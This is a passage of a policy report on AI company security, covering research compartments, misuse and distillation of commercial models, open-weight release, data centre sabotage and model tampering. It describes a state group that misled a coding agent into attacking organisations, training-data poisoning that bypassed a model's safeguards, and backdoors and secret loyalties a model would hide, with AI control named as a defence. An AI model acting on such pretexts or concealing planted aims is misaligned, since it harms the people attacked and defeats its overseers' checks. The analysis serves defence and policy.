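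At ISL4, a researcher first leaves her phone and watch in a locker and passes a biometric check. The building has no Wi-Fi. The most sensitive production work runs on a network with no internet connection, and she cannot use an outside company's online coding assistant. She discusses the most sensitive ideas only in a soundproofed room, and can access them only with a second authorised person involved. Any notes she writes from another team's summary carry the same restrictions as the summary, and her working copies expire.

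Guards may search a researcher's bag when she leaves. She can't log in from a hotel or a shared office, and she needs approval to travel abroad. The company reviews her papers, blog posts and social media profiles where they might touch on sensitive work. She also has to report relationships that could expose her to pressure.

For ISL4, RAND suggests circulating slightly altered versions of training recipes or settings, so that a leaked copy identifies the person who leaked it. This could damage the research itself, because a researcher who builds an experiment on an altered setting may get a misleading result and not know why. A company could avoid this by altering only details that don't affect results, but that is difficult because researchers often discover by experiment which details matter.

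### What compartments cost a research company

OpenAI has already tried part of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, describes a practice called information tenting, in which employees can access only the projects they have clearance for. Staff could discuss o1, then in development under the codename Strawberry, only with colleagues who also had access. The company also introduced biometric checks, which RAND places at ISL4, so companies do not always adopt security measures in the order of RAND's levels. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI.

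**Slower work** is the most direct drawback, and it can use up the lead that secrecy is meant to protect. Suppose restrictions make a company's research 20 per cent slower. Over a year it makes 9.6 months' worth of progress and loses 2.4 months of its lead over a rival working at the company's original speed, even if nothing leaks. The restrictions are worthwhile only if they prevent leaks that would have reduced its lead by more than that. RAND does not estimate the slowdown or the loss from leaks. It expects few burdens at ISL1 and ISL2, noticeable ones at ISL3, and a fundamental change in how a company operates at ISL4 and ISL5.

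AI tools may add to the burden of protecting research ideas. From ISL2 upwards, RAND wants companies to review any use of highly sensitive ideas as training data, and to keep the resulting models within the same security boundary. A company could not both give its AI agents everything its researchers know and keep that knowledge compartmentalised.

Hiring also gets harder, especially at ISL5. RAND suggests limiting some ideas to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons, and not routinely sharing them with foreign nationals. It also says staff might have to live on site. A company that recruits researchers internationally would lose part of its staff under the first rule, and many of the rest would probably refuse to live on site. Publication reviews can also make hiring harder, because researchers build their reputations on papers and may prefer an employer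 who lets them publish.

Outside scrutiny suffers when a company can classify its own work. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in a training programme for AI safety researchers, argues that leading companies already keep some safety research internal and that their managers may have incentives to do so, though its author admits that it is speculative in places. A review process meant to stop training recipes from leaking could also hold back an embarrassing safety result, and outsiders would not know which had happened. RAND includes protection for whistleblowers at ISL2, but at ISL4 the company may monitor employees' communications and movements, which would discourage many people from using that protection.

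### Whether the secrecy is worth it

Some critics think this kind of secrecy cannot work, because people take what they know to new jobs, rivals make the same discoveries, and the product itself reveals ideas. RAND cites reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI's Strawberry was such a model, so tenting could hide the concept only until customers used it, though it may have hidden the training details for longer. On this evidence, secrecy can delay the spread of ideas, and a company should weigh the months it expects to gain against the drawbacks of the restrictions.

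Others think secrecy is harmful even when it works. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to a system in which scientists can reach the frontier only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He argues that if AI could endanger the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it, and that "Safety is error correction." He points to medicine and aviation, which became safer because many people could find and fix mistakes.

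The analogy is convincing for safety findings but weaker for a cheap technique that makes any publicly available model better at designing weapons, because people could misuse it before anyone had found a remedy. Defenders of secrecy add that a company with a year's lead can use part of it for safety work only if rivals can't copy its progress in the meantime. This assumes the company would use the time that way, which outsiders can hardly check if the work is secret. Most insights also improve AI generally, so there is no clean way to keep the dangerous ones secret and publish the rest.

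RAND leaves companies to decide which ideas deserve protection. It considers what protection a company would probably need if it wanted, or others expected it, to keep a given idea from a given class of attacker. The experts disagreed about whether the ideas were worth strict measures. Those who called for such measures mostly accepted that the cost would be high, and those who stressed the cost mostly accepted that the measures would be needed to stop a state. Specialists from ordinary cybersecurity also doubted the value of shielded and soundproofed rooms, which most of those from the intelligence world considered essential.

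This neutrality is sensible, but it leaves out the hardest part of the decision. RAND gives companies detailed lists of safeguards but only general questions for deciding which ideas need them. It also recommends that companies which might need ISL3 or higher within several years start preparing buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, which means spending money before they know whether their ideas justify it. The study does not show that AI companies should reach ISL4. To support that claim, someone would have to measure how much the restrictions slow research, perhaps by comparing similar teams inside and outside a compartment.

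## Misuse through ordinary access, copying by distillation, and open models

When a company sells access to a model, some customers cause harm without breaking into the company's systems. Criminals can ask the model for help, and rivals can train their own models on its answers. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without the company knowing. Security levels for weights do little to prevent any of this.

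### Customers who misuse the model

RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) lists several recent cases of misuse. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals were preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a mass scale, and it had high confidence that AI had helped them develop the attack. In July, OpenAI reported disrupting a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment fraud, romance fraud and police impersonation. In an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), scammers often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. A friendly message about golf is harmless by itself, so a filter that checks one request at a time has little chance of catching the scam.

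Users can also lie about their purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, and the agent then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's work because it sometimes invented results.

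Policy organisations and government agencies recommend monitoring, customer checks, staged release and the sharing of threat information. Monitoring alone is weak because few customers are criminals. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to criminals, and its detector flags 90 per cent of the criminals and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 90 criminals and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to a criminal. To tell the two groups apart, the company needs other information, such as who the customer is and whether the account shares a payment card with others.

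Customer checks provide information about who uses a model, but in 2026 even a leading company knew little about its customers. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski say the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

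In a staged release, a company first gives a powerful model to a small vetted group, such as people who repair widely used software, and admits others later. This gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the same model to find them, but someone has to choose the first group. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that a narrow circle increasingly decides who gets access, on national security grounds and on terms that outsiders cannot see, and predicts that this will lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture. A company could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal.

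Companies also need to warn each other, because a customer banned by one can open an account with another. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, making it one of the few priorities on both lists. In the United States, much of this sharing depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they exchange technical details of attacks. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), Congress had extended the law only until 11 December 2026. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it to 2035, but in early November the Senate had not begun debating its own version.

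### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's scores for every possible next token. AI companies seldom reveal all those scores, so anyone copying a commercial model usually works from its text:

1. The copier writes or generates many prompts on the skills it wants, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and collects the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them.
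3. It discards poor answers.
4. It fine-tunes the student to give similar answers.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, explains that developers usually follow fine-tuning on copied answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts difficult problems and gets a reward for solving them. A student model that has learned from a stronger one can solve more of the problems, so it also learns more from this stage. Its developer can then use the improved student to help train the next base model.

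Copiers can also use the teacher model as a grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that accounts the company linked to DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria. The grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, so the copier does not need to build its own grader.

Distillation is cheap compared with original development. Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of obtaining 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $15 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $430,000. The copier also has to pay for its own training, but the reported cost of training GPT-4 in 2023 was about 180 times the cost of these answers.

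The student still needs a capable base model, and building one takes a great deal of computing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), said that blocking distillation would soon affect the refinement of existing models, while limits on remote computing would have a major effect on the large training runs behind new flagships. Distillation also cannot easily copy what the teacher's answers do not show. If a model refuses to write working attack software, its answers provide no examples to learn from, unless the copier gets around the refusals. The answers also do not normally contain the teacher's weights or architecture.

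### The campaigns alleged in 2026

American companies and officials made a series of accusations about distillation during the year. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, eSecurity Planet, Johnson (2026), *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, and a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

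| Announced in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Companies and researchers seeking an advantage | More than 100,000 requests in one campaign |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | More than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| By July | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks |
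| September | Anthropic | Several Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI | Nearly 200 million exchanges |

These campaigns are hard to detect. The Alibaba figures work out at 1,152 exchanges per account, or about 27 a day, which is no more than a busy programmer might send. A limit on each account that was low enough to stop the copying would also annoy honest customers. Anthropic says it found the DeepSeek campaign by comparing accounts, which had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also says that other companies saw some of the same actors on their own platforms, which is a good reason to share information.

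DeepSeek is the best known of the accused companies, but Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to it, less than 1 per cent of February's total. A copier who asks for grades or carefully chosen reasoning may need far fewer exchanges than one who collects general answers, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a copier gained.

The evidence comes mostly from the accusers, who hold account records that outsiders cannot inspect and who gain commercially if governments restrict their competitors. In July, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model, but did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot has attributed K3's gains to changes to the model's architecture. Both accounts may be partly true, because Fable had come out so recently that copying it could probably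 have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. China's Ministry of Commerce said in September that the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique.

Reuters reported more indirect evidence in November. A person familiar with Z.AI said that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model. If so, the company had been gaining something useful from other companies' models, since blocking useless copying would not have caused a delay. But the claim came from one anonymous source, and new American limits on computing threatened to delay the model further.

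In an objection that bears on any new law, Johnson points out that American AI companies built their own models largely by collecting other people's work from the internet, and that several face lawsuits for doing so without permission or payment. A government can punish fraud and the use of false identities without settling that dispute, but treating a breach of the companies' terms as theft is harder to justify while their own use of other people's work is still in court.

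### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on what it called adversarial distillation. The office promised to share information about the attackers with companies, develop good practice for stopping them and explore ways to hold them accountable. It also recognised that distillation has legitimate uses, such as making a small, cheap model from a company's own large one. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, called the promised actions underwhelming.

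IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) called the memorandum a meaningful first step but found three gaps:

- **Chip exports.** The memorandum did not connect distillation with export controls on advanced chips, although a copier needs such chips to train the student at scale.
- **Remote computing.** It did not consider Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centres outside China.
- **Accountability.** It did not name the legal powers the government would use against copiers or explain how it would enforce them.

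The government has since acted most on remote computing. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies headquartered in China. VOA reports that some operators already providing such computing need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

Government policy on chip exports had partly worked against the memorandum. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the chip in question to China.

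### The model theft bill

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April, would require officials to identify foreign companies that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or sold access to fraudulent accounts. Officials would have 180 days from the bill becoming law to do this, and the government would publish a list of attackers. A committee of officials would vote on adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, and the president could freeze assets.

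The bill defines an attack broadly, as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, where the copier either gets around access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. It also counts any foreign person who carries out such an attack as an "entity of concern". Read literally, the bill covers a French start-up that openly paid for a chatbot and trained a small model on its answers against the terms of service. A narrower bill would require deception, evasion of controls or large scale as well as a breach of terms. Companies write those terms, so the present wording would let them partly decide which foreign competitors count as attackers.

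IAPS considers the bill a strong framework but names four gaps:

1. It does not deal with antitrust and privacy law, which may stop companies from cooperating against copiers.
2. It does not expressly let agencies share what they learn with the rest of the government.
3. It does not stop federal agencies from using models built by the copiers.
4. It does not establish that extraction attacks are trade secret theft, which would make sanctions under a 2022 intellectual property law easier to use.

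IAPS proposes an amendment for each of these. The fourth would change the most and is the hardest to defend. The Institute for Law & AI concludes that a trade secret claim over distillation, as the companies describe it, is very unlikely to succeed under current law. IAPS's amendment would have Congress declare that the named copiers had engaged in activity connected with significant trade secret theft, which a court would probably not find. Congress can do this, but it should decide openly whether the answers a company sells to its customers deserve trade secret protection.

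IAPS also suggests updating the assessment at least once a year for five years, instead of once a year for three, and correcting the wording in several places. One important correction, which appears in an endnote, concerns the committee's vote. The version introduced in April requires the committee to vote, within 210 days of the bill becoming law, on companies that officials identify after they finish the first assessment. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the vote covers only companies identified over about a month. The companies that American firms accused in 2026 could therefore avoid a vote, although the president could still sanction them.

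The government could act without the bill. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, recommends escalating gradually with existing powers, including the Entity List and emergency sanctions. The bill would mainly add deadlines, a public list and a compulsory vote.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none after a meeting on 22 April, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Lau and colleagues name four chip bills whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add to the year-end defence bill, but not this one. If it does not pass before a new Congress begins in January 2027, it will have to start again. A separate bill from October, described in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, would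 have NIST and industry define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them, but it has only reached a House committee.

### What a theft gains when open models are close behind

Open-weight models weaken the case for guarding closed ones. If anyone can soon download an equally good model, stealing a closed one gives a thief only a temporary advantage. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models lag closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at about four months, while IAPS cites a British government estimate of about eight months for the leading Chinese open models.

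Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a thief needs one month to get a stolen copy running. The thief's advantage lasts from when the copy starts running until an equally good open model is available.

| When the theft happens | Advantage if open models trail by 4 months | Advantage if they trail by 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as training ends | 6 months | 10 months |
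| On the day of release | 3 months | 7 months |
| Three months after release | None | 4 months |
| The company never releases the model | Until someone else develops the same abilities | Until someone else develops the same abilities |

If open models trail by four months, stealing a model that has been on sale for three months is pointless for anyone who only wants its general abilities. Stealing it as soon as training ends still gives the thief a lead of half a year. Each month of lead also matters more when progress is fast. IAPS reports that the British government now thinks frontier capabilities double every four months, compared with every eight months previously. On that measure, an open model that trails by four months is half as capable as the leading model, and one that trails by eight is a quarter as capable.

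A single figure for the lag between open and closed models also hides large differences between abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open model, in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Another test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser. K3 never ran its own code, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' outside safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got much less help from those models, but a thief with the weights would not have faced those safeguards.

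The lag is least informative about abilities that a company never releases. Rivals cannot distil them without public answers to copy, and an open model will match them only when its developers make the same advance themselves. A company with a limited security budget should therefore give its strongest protection to unreleased models and to abilities it withholds from customers, and can accept weaker protection for a model that open rivals have already matched.

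The lag may not stay short either. If open developers rely on distillation, better safeguards will slow them. The Chinese government may also limit what they publish. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding AI technologies to its list of controlled exports and began requiring companies to register some transfers abroad while it considers the change. Either development would make stolen weights more valuable.

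### Releasing weights by degrees

Police who investigate the misuse of a closed model can ask the company for its records. A model running on a suspect's own computer leaves no records with its developer, so police may have to get into the computer itself. RUSI says that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, but that open ones are easier to misuse. It wants the British government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models, and to prepare guidance and working relationships, before criminals use such models routinely. These steps would be cheap and would not restrict research, but they would help only after someone comes under suspicion.

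Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to act earlier, through tiered release. A developer would test a model before publishing it and open it only as far as the evidence shows that the risks are manageable. Their main reason is that nobody can recall a published model. Licences offer little protection. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its model for that purpose. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it.

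As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A voluntary system therefore protects the public only as well as its least careful participant, and a national law does not reach foreign developers. For example, the British and American testers reported on 23 July that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting attacks. Moonshot's deadline for releasing the full weights was four days later, and neither government had the power to stop the release.

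The case for openness is strong as well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that open models support research, let many people look for flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the market. Open models also protect users from losing access. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one safeguard against a repeat. The evidence for economic benefits is weaker. Özcan and colleagues infer them mostly from studies of open-source software and open science, because few studies measure the effect of open AI models directly.

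Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which sells closed models, accepts open ones where the risks are limited and wants compulsory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models. The law firm warns that limiting access may favour large companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. It wants regulation to be based on a model's capabilities and risks, not its openness alone. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* similarly argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights.

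The same duty would still affect open and closed models differently. A developer can correct a mistake in a closed model after release by adding a filter or closing accounts, but has to find problems in an open model beforehand. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence before a company publishes the weights of a model that is far ahead of existing open ones in a dangerous skill, such as finding software flaws. For a model that only matches what people can already download, extra tests would delay useful work and prevent little harm.

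## Sabotage of data centres and tampering with models

Attackers can seriously harm an AI company without stealing anything. They can stop its work by damaging a data centre's power supply, cooling or network connections, or they can tamper with a model, for example by poisoning its training data, planting hidden behaviour or altering its training code. The company notices a damaged data centre at once, so the harm depends mostly on how long repairs take. Tampering does the most harm when nobody notices, because people keep trusting the model.

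*AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for IAPS, argues that tampering gets too little attention. RAND has given companies a framework for guarding model weights, and companies have a reason to keep data centres running because outages cost them revenue. But that incentive prepares them better for ordinary breakdowns than for deliberate attacks. For example, a company that has planned for one failed generator may not have planned for an attacker who wants to destroy them all.

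### Why measures against copying are not enough

Limiting outgoing data is the best protection for model weights, but it does not stop poisoned text, which is incoming and can be very small. Even a network with no outside connection has to take in training data, which could be poisoned. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the weights, but it works the same way whether or not the model has been tampered with. None of these measures protects a data centre's cooling plant from sabotage.

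Some safeguards help against both theft and tampering. An insider-threat programme may catch an engineer who plans to alter the weights as well as one who plans to sell them. Other safeguards conflict. RAND advises companies to keep their weights in a few monitored places, but a company that wants to survive the loss of a data centre needs a copy somewhere else, with enough chips to run it.

A second secure site costs much more than an encrypted backup. Harris and Harris write that a company without a second site must either stop work if it loses its fortified data centre or move to a weaker site, where a state can steal the model. They conclude that a company in a race cannot protect its weights from theft unless it also protects its data centre from destruction. The SL5 draft keeps each weight enclave in a single building, so a company following it would need a second enclave to keep working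 after losing the first.

### The $20,000 attack

In a Gladstone AI report published in April 2025 after a year of research and interviews, Harris and Harris claim that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. The claim comes from a visit in November 2024, when former special forces operators and intelligence professionals assessed a site's security.

The claim combines two people's estimates. One operator estimated the cost, assuming the attacker already had all the necessary parts. Harris and Harris also give a looser range of $20,000 to $30,000. The site's security lead estimated the repair time: "A year? Six months at least."

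They also say that simple add-ons costing a few hundred thousand dollars would block the cheapest versions of the attack. If the site loses its value evenly over five years, six idle months would waste about $200 million. A $300,000 fix that worked would then be worth buying if the chance of such an attack over the site's life were above 0.15 per cent. An operator can therefore justify the fix without knowing whether the $20,000 estimate is right.

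The warning about retrofitting concerns a much higher standard, the level of security a superintelligence project would need, which is roughly RAND's SL5. Harris and Harris say that several teams have studied whether an existing data centre could reach that level, and that their preliminary answer is no. One reason is that servers would have to stand well away from the building's walls so that outsiders could not pick up leaked signals, which changes the whole layout. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets".

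The report does not name the teams, but some outside work reaches a similar conclusion. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides with a RAND contact, Comer and Young (2026) judge that adding controls to a general-purpose site "has limited upside". They describe a custom design with restrictions much like those of RAND's secure inference sites.

The Gladstone report redacts the method, the component and much of the advice, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operator had considered guards and cameras, whether other data centres share the weakness, or whether the cheap fix would stop a determined attacker. The estimate also gives only a cost, not the chance of success or the chance that anyone will try.

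Harris and Harris told TIME that, in earlier incidents, an attacker had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, and an attack on a particular component would have shut a similar site for months if it had succeeded. TIME's article doesn't name the companies or give dates or places. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that the report's separate claims about OpenAI's security appeared outdated.

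### What attacks on real data centres have shown

In 2026, armed forces began to attack data centres openly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes two campaigns. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of the Russian internet company Yandex's sites, disrupting email, payments and navigation. The Yandex sites housed American-designed AI chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

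The Gulf strikes support the claim about long repairs. In September, about six months after the strikes, AWS said it could not restore the data and resources that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or other copies. The strikes are weaker evidence for the $20,000 claim, because they were acts of war in or near a conflict, not covert sabotage of a guarded site in the United States.

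Evidence about covert attackers is less specific to data centres. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports American agencies' warnings that state-sponsored hackers are gaining footholds in critical infrastructure networks so that they can disrupt the infrastructure in a crisis. The note also mentions an attack in October 2026 on the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, which forced shops to throw away stock. Data centres depend on similar control systems for cooling, and Mint's *Decoded* notes that damage to cooling or power can disable a site even if its servers are intact.

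People without state backing could also carry out a cheap attack. The Soufan Center, a security research group, reports in *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) that online threats to sabotage AI data centres had multiplied over the previous year. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a data centre. Neither report shows that such people could disable a large site, but these attackers have less to lose than a state that fears retaliation.

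### Parts, walls and spare capacity

How long an outage lasts depends largely on replacement parts. Harris and Harris say that many critical components are on back-order for years and that Chinese companies are the main or only suppliers of some. They expect deliveries to slow without explanation if China decides it needs the parts itself. Chinese parts could also contain backdoors. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from mining to installation.

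No operator can do that soon, so the practical proposals are narrower. Harris and Harris want the government to guarantee purchases of a trusted alternative to the small controller chip that monitors a server even when the server is switched off. They say a single Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of these chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests using the Defense Production Act to put some orders for scarce transformers and gas turbines ahead of others. IFP (2025) would also speed up permits for builders that accept stricter security. The condition matters because builders in a hurry may take whatever parts are available.

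Guards and fences do little against an attack from the air. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says most industry standards concentrate on controlling who enters the building, according to Interfax-Ukraine's version of a *Scientific American* article. An analyst at the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, recommends shields around generators and ventilation units, and screens that block the view from above. Radar and cameras can detect a drone, but aviation law generally forbids data centre operators to jam it or shoot it down without official permission.

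Spare capacity has the best record of protecting against attacks on data centres. When a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the web-hosting company MiroHost in September 2026, only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved computing power in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres to provide redundancy. Spare capacity works well for websites, but training a frontier model can occupy a whole campus of chips, and few companies could leave a second campus idle.

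IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says operators are building at an unprecedented rate and should deal with security now. NIST published a first draft of its official guidance, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in July 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, which would give the sector access to federal security help, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026).

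### Changing a model without anyone noticing

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish four kinds of tampering by their effect on the model.

| Change | Effect | How easily testers can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded ability | The model becomes less capable or wastes computing power | Fairly easily, with ordinary performance tests |
| Political bias | It favours one side whenever a subject comes up | Easily, by asking many questions on sensitive subjects |
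| Backdoor | It misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, such as a phrase or signs that it is working on government software | With difficulty, because the tests may not include the trigger |
| Secret loyalty | It pursues the attacker's aims in many situations without a trigger | With the most difficulty, because the model would try to hide it |

Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not yet capable of a secret loyalty, though later ones may be. They also think deliberate degradation is unlikely for now, because AI is not yet central to weapons development and the United States and China are not in an urgent race. The Gladstone report, by contrast, predicts sabotage as soon as an American company gets close to superintelligence.

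Backdoors are already possible. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. The evidence for this case comes from an account that Pliny co-wrote. Banerjee and Aarne also cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

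Frontier models are much larger than that, but if 250 documents were enough for them too, filtering would have to be extremely accurate. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to publish about 250,000 to get 250 through. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that those 250,000 would still make up only about three in every million tokens of a very large model's training text. A stricter filter would discard useful data. If it wrongly removed 1 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens they assume, the company would lose a trillion tokens.

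An outsider who poisons public text cannot know whether the company will collect it, but an insider can study the filters and target the smaller, private datasets used in the later stages of training. Experiments suggest such an attack would be hard to stop. In one, an AI judge failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

The likely attackers differ from those in RAND's study of theft. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorists. They give little weight to criminals, because ransomware and theft pay better. They also single out company executives, who might want a powerful model to be loyal to them personally. Executives can often override security controls, and most security programmes report to them.

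Banerjee and Aarne consider it quite plausible that someone would plant bugs in training software to slow a company down, but they leave this out of their analysis. Harris and Harris quote a specialist who says that attackers or accidents have compromised software libraries used by leading AI companies, and suggest that the process for approving software for military systems should cover those libraries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* includes poisoned training runs and attacks on firmware, the basic software built into hardware, among the threats that security standards should address.

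### Finding or containing a tampered model

A company can easily catch some tampering, such as someone swapping in a different model, by computing a short fingerprint of the weights it has approved and checking that the model it runs still matches. This check would not detect poisoned training data, because the approved model already contains the effect of the poisoning. Fingerprints also help less during training, when the weights change constantly.

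Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend several layers of defence. Companies should record where their data came from, store it where any change would be noticed, and plant known malicious samples to check that their filters work. Auditors should then examine the model's weights as well as its answers, since questions alone are unlikely to trigger a well-hidden backdoor. Because these checks may still miss something, companies should also monitor the model, give it narrow tasks and run it in isolated environments, an approach researchers call AI control. Banerjee and Aarne consider it the least developed of their defences, but it is the only one that still helps after the others have failed.

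They also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. This is a sensible precaution against a corrupt insider at one company, but a weaker one against poisoned public data, since competing companies may collect the same web pages and code.

Their most useful recommendation may be an exercise in which private security firms try to poison frontier models while teams from the intelligence agencies test the companies' infrastructure. The results would show how often such attacks succeed, which neither experiments on small models nor expert opinion can establish.

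### A site visit compared with a panel of experts

The visit by Harris and Harris and the scoring exercises of other institutes answer different questions. A visitor can find a weakness that is on nobody's list, and Harris and Harris say that every widely cited assessment they knew of had overlooked this one. One finding is enough to show that a site thought secure is not, but it is weak evidence of how common the weakness is. If only one data centre in twenty had it, a single random visit would find it 5 per cent of the time. If five randomly chosen sites all had it, it would be hard to believe that fewer than about half of all sites did (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05).

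Participants in *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first in importance, but not among the top six for cost-effectiveness. Rankings like this show what informed people worry about most, and others can examine the method. They do not show that an attack would work, and they include only dangers that someone thought to put to the panel. RAND's feasibility scores covered only theft, so they do not show whether sabotage would work either.

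The two methods would work better together. An institute could have former operators visit a dozen randomly chosen data centres, then publish how many had a serious weakness and how much the repairs would cost, without describing any weakness or naming any site. A panel could then score the routes the visitors found for each class of attacker, as RAND did for theft. The companies running the data centres would have to agree to the visits, and those with the weakest security would have the most reason to refuse.

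## Checking company security from outside

A company can refuse to let outsiders inspect its defences, so most of what the public knows about AI companies' security comes from the companies themselves. They publish policies on how they will protect their models, and some also publish reports on how well they are doing. Researchers can score the policies by reading them, but finding out whether the defences work requires access to the company, which creates risks of its own.

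### What the companies promise

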